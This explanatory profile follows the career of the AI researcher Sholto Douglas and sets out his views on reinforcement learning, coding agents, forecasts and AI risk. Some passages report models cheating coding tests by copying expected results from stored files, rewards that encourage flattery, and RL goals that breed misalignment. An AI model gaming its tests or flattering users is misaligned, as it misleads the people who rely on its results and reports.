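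The Gemini report lists Douglas as a core contributor, which it defines as someone with a "significant impact throughout the project". It names hundreds of core contributors in random order, without describing what each of them did. Douglas was not among the leads, who were responsible for particular areas such as infrastructure or data. Levskaya, who had taught him, is in the lower category of contributors, for people who were partially involved, so the categories reflect involvement in this project and not general ability. The list confirms that Douglas had a considerable role, but not whether he was among the ten most important people or the three hundred most important.

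The inference paper is more informative because it has only ten authors. Douglas was listed second and was one of two contacts for questions, so his co-authors evidently trusted him to answer for the work within months of his arrival. But all three of his mentors were also authors, and the paper does not show which ideas were his.

Douglas told Patel that thousands of Google engineers, probably tens of thousands, were about as good at software as he was, and that many might do better on a well-defined task. He thought his advantage lay in choosing important problems that others had neglected, often because one team was waiting for another, and then seeing to every part of the solution himself. He also said that none of his impact had come from working alone, because he would start in a direction and persuade others to join him. Though modest about his programming, he was claiming good judgement,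 which is much harder for an outsider to check.

Douglas said he worked with Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, on particular projects that interested Brin, who worked with other people at other times. He was correcting Patel's suggestion that he spent half or most of his days programming alongside Brin. Brin is also listed among Gemini's core contributors. Douglas thought it helped that he went into the office every day, and he said he had benefited a lot from close friendships with people in the leadership. He tried to use the proper channels first, but when an argument with another team stalled, he could take it to these friends, an option few of the engineers he considered his equals would have had.

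## The move to Anthropic and the work on reinforcement learning

Douglas joined Anthropic in about February 2025. The investor Joe Lonsdale interviewed him in August 2026 and published the conversation on 2 October. According to Huxiu's *2万亿美元估值靠什么撑？* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation, Douglas said he had worked at DeepMind for two years and then at Anthropic for 18 months. He had probably been at Google for longer than two years, since mid-2022, but he may have counted from April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain. Patel's interviews are consistent with a move in February 2025. Douglas was still at Google in the spring of 2024, and he had moved by 22 May 2025, when Dwarkesh Podcast's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025) came out.

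Douglas has given few reasons for the move. Neither he nor Patel raised it when they spoke in May 2025. In October 2025 he told Turck that Anthropic concentrates on coding because it is the fastest way to make an economic difference and to get AI to help with AI research. That explains the company's strategy but may not be why he joined. Nicholas Marwell, a colleague who took part in the Lonsdale interview, said that he himself had been worried about AI safety before joining. Douglas mentioned Anthropic only as one of the companies whose research standards he had tried to reach in his evenings and weekends.

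Many others made the same move. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) cites a finding by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, that almost eleven engineers left DeepMind for Anthropic for each one who went the other way. Some imbalance was to be expected, since DeepMind was much larger and Anthropic was hiring fast. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, moved in March 2025, partly because he was frustrated by the obstacles to publishing his work at DeepMind (Willison, 2025, *Career Update*), though this is not evidence of why Douglas moved. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, followed in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*.

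In May 2025 Patel introduced Douglas as the person "scaling RL". Lonsdale introduced him in August 2026 as a technical lead for RL, the most recent description of his job.

### How RL on a language model works

To train a language model with RL, researchers first have it attempt the same task many times, and a program scores each attempt. The score is called a verifiable reward if a program can check it automatically, for example by running tests on code. Researchers then repeat the process with harder tasks and more computing power.

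Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of dates, and the model makes eight attempts. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. Two pass the tests and score 1, and six fail and score 0, so the average is 0.25. In its simplest form, a common method from the Chinese company DeepSeek compares each attempt with that average:

passing attempt: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75

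failing attempt: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

Training then makes every token in the two passing attempts slightly more probable and every token in the six failing ones slightly less probable, in proportion to these figures. This assigns credit crudely, since a failing attempt may contain ten good steps and one bad one, and training makes all eleven less probable. But over many attempts the good steps also appear in programs that pass, so on balance they become more probable.

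If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time has a 90% chance of producing a mix of passes and failures in eight attempts. At a success rate of 1% or 99%, the chance is about 8%. The tasks therefore have to get harder as the model improves, but they can't start out too hard.

The method requires a lot of inference. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the model has to generate 80,000 tokens to get eight scores. Bricken pointed out to Patel that in pre-training the model gets a correction at every token.

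Generating text is also the part of inference that uses chips least efficiently, as Douglas and his co-authors had shown at Google. In RL, unlike with a chatbot, no user is waiting for a reply, so engineers can run very large batches and let each attempt take longer. But in the simplest arrangement, the model cannot learn from a batch until its longest attempt is finished.

The compute needed for inference also affects how large the model should be. Douglas said that a tiny model would run fast but never find a solution to reward, while one with 100 trillion weights would learn well from each attempt but produce attempts too slowly. Researchers look for the best size in between, which depends on how fast the hardware can run each candidate, so his experience at Google was directly useful. He told students in the same interview that an extremely efficient implementation of a language model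 would probably get them a job offer, because few people can take charge of a model's whole performance. His knowledge of Google's TPUs is still relevant because Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion over five years to renting them, according to Huxiu.

### Why it began to work

In May 2025 Douglas told Patel that the biggest change of the past year was that RL on language models "has finally worked". He said it could now give models the reliability and performance of a human expert, given the right feedback, but that this had been shown conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics.

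One reason was a better way to score answers. Companies had earlier trained chatbots on people's preferences between pairs of answers, which made the answers more agreeable but not necessarily more correct. People are poor judges of which answer is better and tend to favour longer ones, for example. A test that code either passes or fails is much harder to cheat on, though not impossible. Douglas said models sometimes found the expected results in stored files and copied those values into their programs.

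The other reason was a better starting point. In RL papers from around 2017, he said, performance stayed flat for a long time while the system worked out the basic mechanics of its world, like a robot arm that never happens to open the drawer. A language model can already do some of the tasks after pre-training, so it earns rewards almost at once. Douglas used the same point to explain why AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, did not lead straight to general AI. One side wins almost every game of Go, so AlphaZero always had something to learn from, but it had no comparable way to start on tasks in the real world.

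Companies had not yet spent much on RL. Patel recalled Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writing that the sums were around $1 million, compared with hundreds of millions for pre-training. Douglas said it made sense to get the method right before paying for a large run, much as it can make sense to delay a space mission because a ship launched later, with better technology, would arrive first. He expected spending to rise quickly, and noted that OpenAI had used ten times as much computing power for its reasoning model o3 as for its predecessor, o1.

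Patel doubted that RL adds any ability. He cited a study from Tsinghua University in which an ordinary pre-trained model, given enough tries, solved as many problems as one trained with RL. On that view, RL only makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already give. Douglas replied that the study had probably used little computing power for RL, and that DeepMind's game-playing programs had gone beyond human knowledge from rewards alone. Bricken added that finding the right answer reliably is most of what people want from a model.

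Later results favour Douglas's view. Marwell told Lonsdale that models had begun to prove mathematical results that people had long failed to prove, mainly by combining existing ideas in new ways. Pre-training and the tools around the models had also improved, so these proofs don't show how much RL contributed. But it has become hard to argue that RL only refines abilities a model already has.

### Coding as the leading sign

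Douglas called software engineering the leading indicator of what AI will do to other work, because code is easy to check and valuable to sell. He also said that researchers put effort into the skills they respect in themselves. They are impressed by a model that beats them at a mathematics competition, but not by one that is better than them at Excel.

By the same reasoning, he thought AI was more likely to contribute to a Nobel Prize than to write a Pulitzer-winning novel, because scientific work has more checkable steps. AI research is convenient to score because researchers can see whether a change lowers the loss.

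Douglas told Lonsdale that 18 months earlier he had written nearly all his code line by line. A few months after joining Anthropic, he was instead telling a model what to write next every few minutes and checking its work often. By August 2026 he could give a model one or two days' work at a time, and several models were working on RL research with his team while he gave the interview.

### His forecasts

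In May 2025 Douglas asked Patel to hold him to his predictions. The table adds one that he made to Turck in October 2025.

| Forecast | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents do nearly a day of a junior engineer's work, or a couple of hours of competent independent work | End of 2025 to May 2026 | Met, by his account |
| A model applies three effects in Photoshop, or books a flight | May 2026 | Unclear, as he set no standard of reliability |
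| A model reliably fills out company expense reports and points out what it is unsure of | End of 2026 | A few weeks left |
| Models begin to learn on the job | May 2026 to May 2027 | Open |
| An AI can take over a white-collar job | "Very likely" by May 2027, almost certain by May 2030 | Open |
| AI matches people on most computer tasks | October 2027 to October 2028 | Open |

The coding forecast was good. Its two versions differ a lot in difficulty, but the models he described in August 2026 exceed both, often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He gave that description three months after the deadline, so it doesn't show exactly when the models reached that level. In October 2025 he had discussed coding sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked for 30 hours, correcting its own mistakes and keeping notes. Those 30 hours are the time the model spent,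 not the time a person would have needed for the same work.

His forecasts about other computer work were more conditional. He said he would be extremely surprised if there were no reasonably robust computer-use agents by May 2026. But he left himself what he called an escape hatch of sorts, which was that if coding was far ahead by then, the companies might have put all their effort there. When Patel asked whether a model would be able to do his taxes, Douglas said it would if someone at one of the labs cared about it. Patel objected that this was "not a real prediction", and he was right, because any failure could be blamed on a lack of interest.

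Douglas's forecasts for office work in general may have moved slightly later. In May 2025 he thought a replacement for a white-collar worker was very likely within two years, and in October he gave two to three years for most computer tasks. The claims differ, but even the early end of the October range is five months after the end of the May one. Other people's forecasts moved further. The podcaster Rob Wiblin described how forecasts of transformative AI shortened in early 2025 and then lengthened in the second half of the year.

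Douglas argued against that mood when he spoke to Turck. The consultancy Global Advisors quotes him as saying that people had announced a plateau every month for three years, while the training process was still "held together by duct tape". If so, there were many ways left to improve the models. Those improvements would not necessarily all be large, but progress in coding and mathematics since then has supported his view.

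He also expected a shortage of computing power for inference in 2027 and 2028. He estimated that one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, could produce about 1,000 tokens a second from a model with 100 billion weights. Patel cited a paper that put human thought at about 10 tokens a second, which would make one chip equal to 100 people. The 100 million such chips that Patel expected by 2028 would then equal 10 billion people. Yet Douglas had just said that the world might get tens of millions of AI geniuses rather than a doubling of its population. The 10 billion figure depends on treating a model's token as equal to a person's, an assumption both men questioned.

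### Learning on the job

Patel's main objection was that models do not learn the way employees do. A new employee is not very useful at first but improves over months through small corrections and by noticing mistakes. A model can build an understanding of a task during a session but loses it when the session ends. Patel said that if companies have to build a separate training environment for every skill, one at a time, automating office work could take a decade.

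Douglas conceded that there was no evidence that models could learn from as few examples as people do, but he thought the evidence showed they could learn very difficult things if the feedback was clean enough. Models could already keep written notes about a user's wishes. He considered it an open question whether notes would be enough or whether each user's corrections would have to change the model's weights.

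Douglas thought the obstacles to learning on the job were more social than technical, but his own examples were technical. He said a thumbs-up from a user can be a terrible reward because it encourages flattery. When Claude wrote code that was 90% right, he often closed the suggestion and copied out the part he wanted. A system that counted this as a rejection would wrongly learn to avoid code that was mostly right.

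The same difficulty arises wherever no program can check the result. Douglas pointed to an OpenAI study in which doctors wrote criteria for marking answers to medical questions, such as whether the answer recommended a particular step, and a model did the marking. His rule of thumb was that if a person off the street could apply the criteria, a model probably could too. He admitted that judging writing was harder because it requires taste. He said a friend at one of the companies had tried to teach models to write and had trouble even finding human writers whose taste he trusted. In biology, results can be checked, but researchers have to wait for cells to grow.

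Douglas argued that even if nobody found a better algorithm, existing methods could automate white-collar work given enough data on each job, and that total salaries are so large that collecting the data would be worth the cost. This answers the claim that automation is impossible without continual learning, but it is a weaker answer on timing, because gathering data and writing criteria for thousands of occupations is the slow work Patel had described. He expected this problem to shrink as companies spent more on RL. Small models from the GPT-2 era had needed separate training for each task, while GPT-4 did many tasks well without it, and he thought RL would follow the same course.

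### Risks and a coordinated slowdown

RL can give a model misaligned goals. Patel asked why a model that cheats on a test of its code would want to take over the world. Douglas answered that the model learns to get the reward, and cheating is only one way to do so. He expected tasks to grow from passing tests to goals such as making money on the internet. That goal suits RL because it is easy to score. But he saw "incredible scope for misalignment" in it, because many harmful actions also make money.

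Douglas feared a decade in which people lose their jobs before they see much benefit from AI, because models become good at office work by default, whereas new medicines need laboratories and cheaper goods need robots. He thought robots lag behind mainly because the internet is full of code but has no equivalent record of human movement, a shortage he had faced in his own robotics projects. He advised governments to secure computing power for their companies, measure how well AI does the tasks that make up their economies, and prevent those who already own shares and land from getting most of the gains.

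In 2026 he and Marwell named unemployment, biological weapons and cyberattacks as their main concerns and described the last two as present dangers. One of the two (Huxiu does not say which) thought that attackers had the advantage in cybersecurity at the time, but that defenders would gain it within two years because they can use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses first.

Douglas told Lonsdale that he could not accept a slowdown in which the United States held back and China carried on. Any real slowdown would have to be fully coordinated, and each side would have to be able to trust the others to keep to it. This fits his remark to Patel that two rival national AI projects would be dramatically worse than a free market. The condition is hard to meet, because countries would need a way to check one another's training runs before anyone slowed down, and the companies would continue until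 then.

Whatever its merits, that position benefits his employer, Anthropic, which sells the models whose progress he forecasts. Between the recording and its release, the company disclosed plans for a stock market listing, an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, and at least $518 billion in long-term commitments, mostly for computing. Those commitments make sense only if the models keep improving and customers keep paying for them.

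Critics also see a commercial motive in the warnings. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported that Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. In the Lonsdale interview, the Anthropic side supported open models and proposed that open and closed models meet the same safety thresholds. Those thresholds would still burden small developers more, because a company with Anthropic's resources can afford far more testing.
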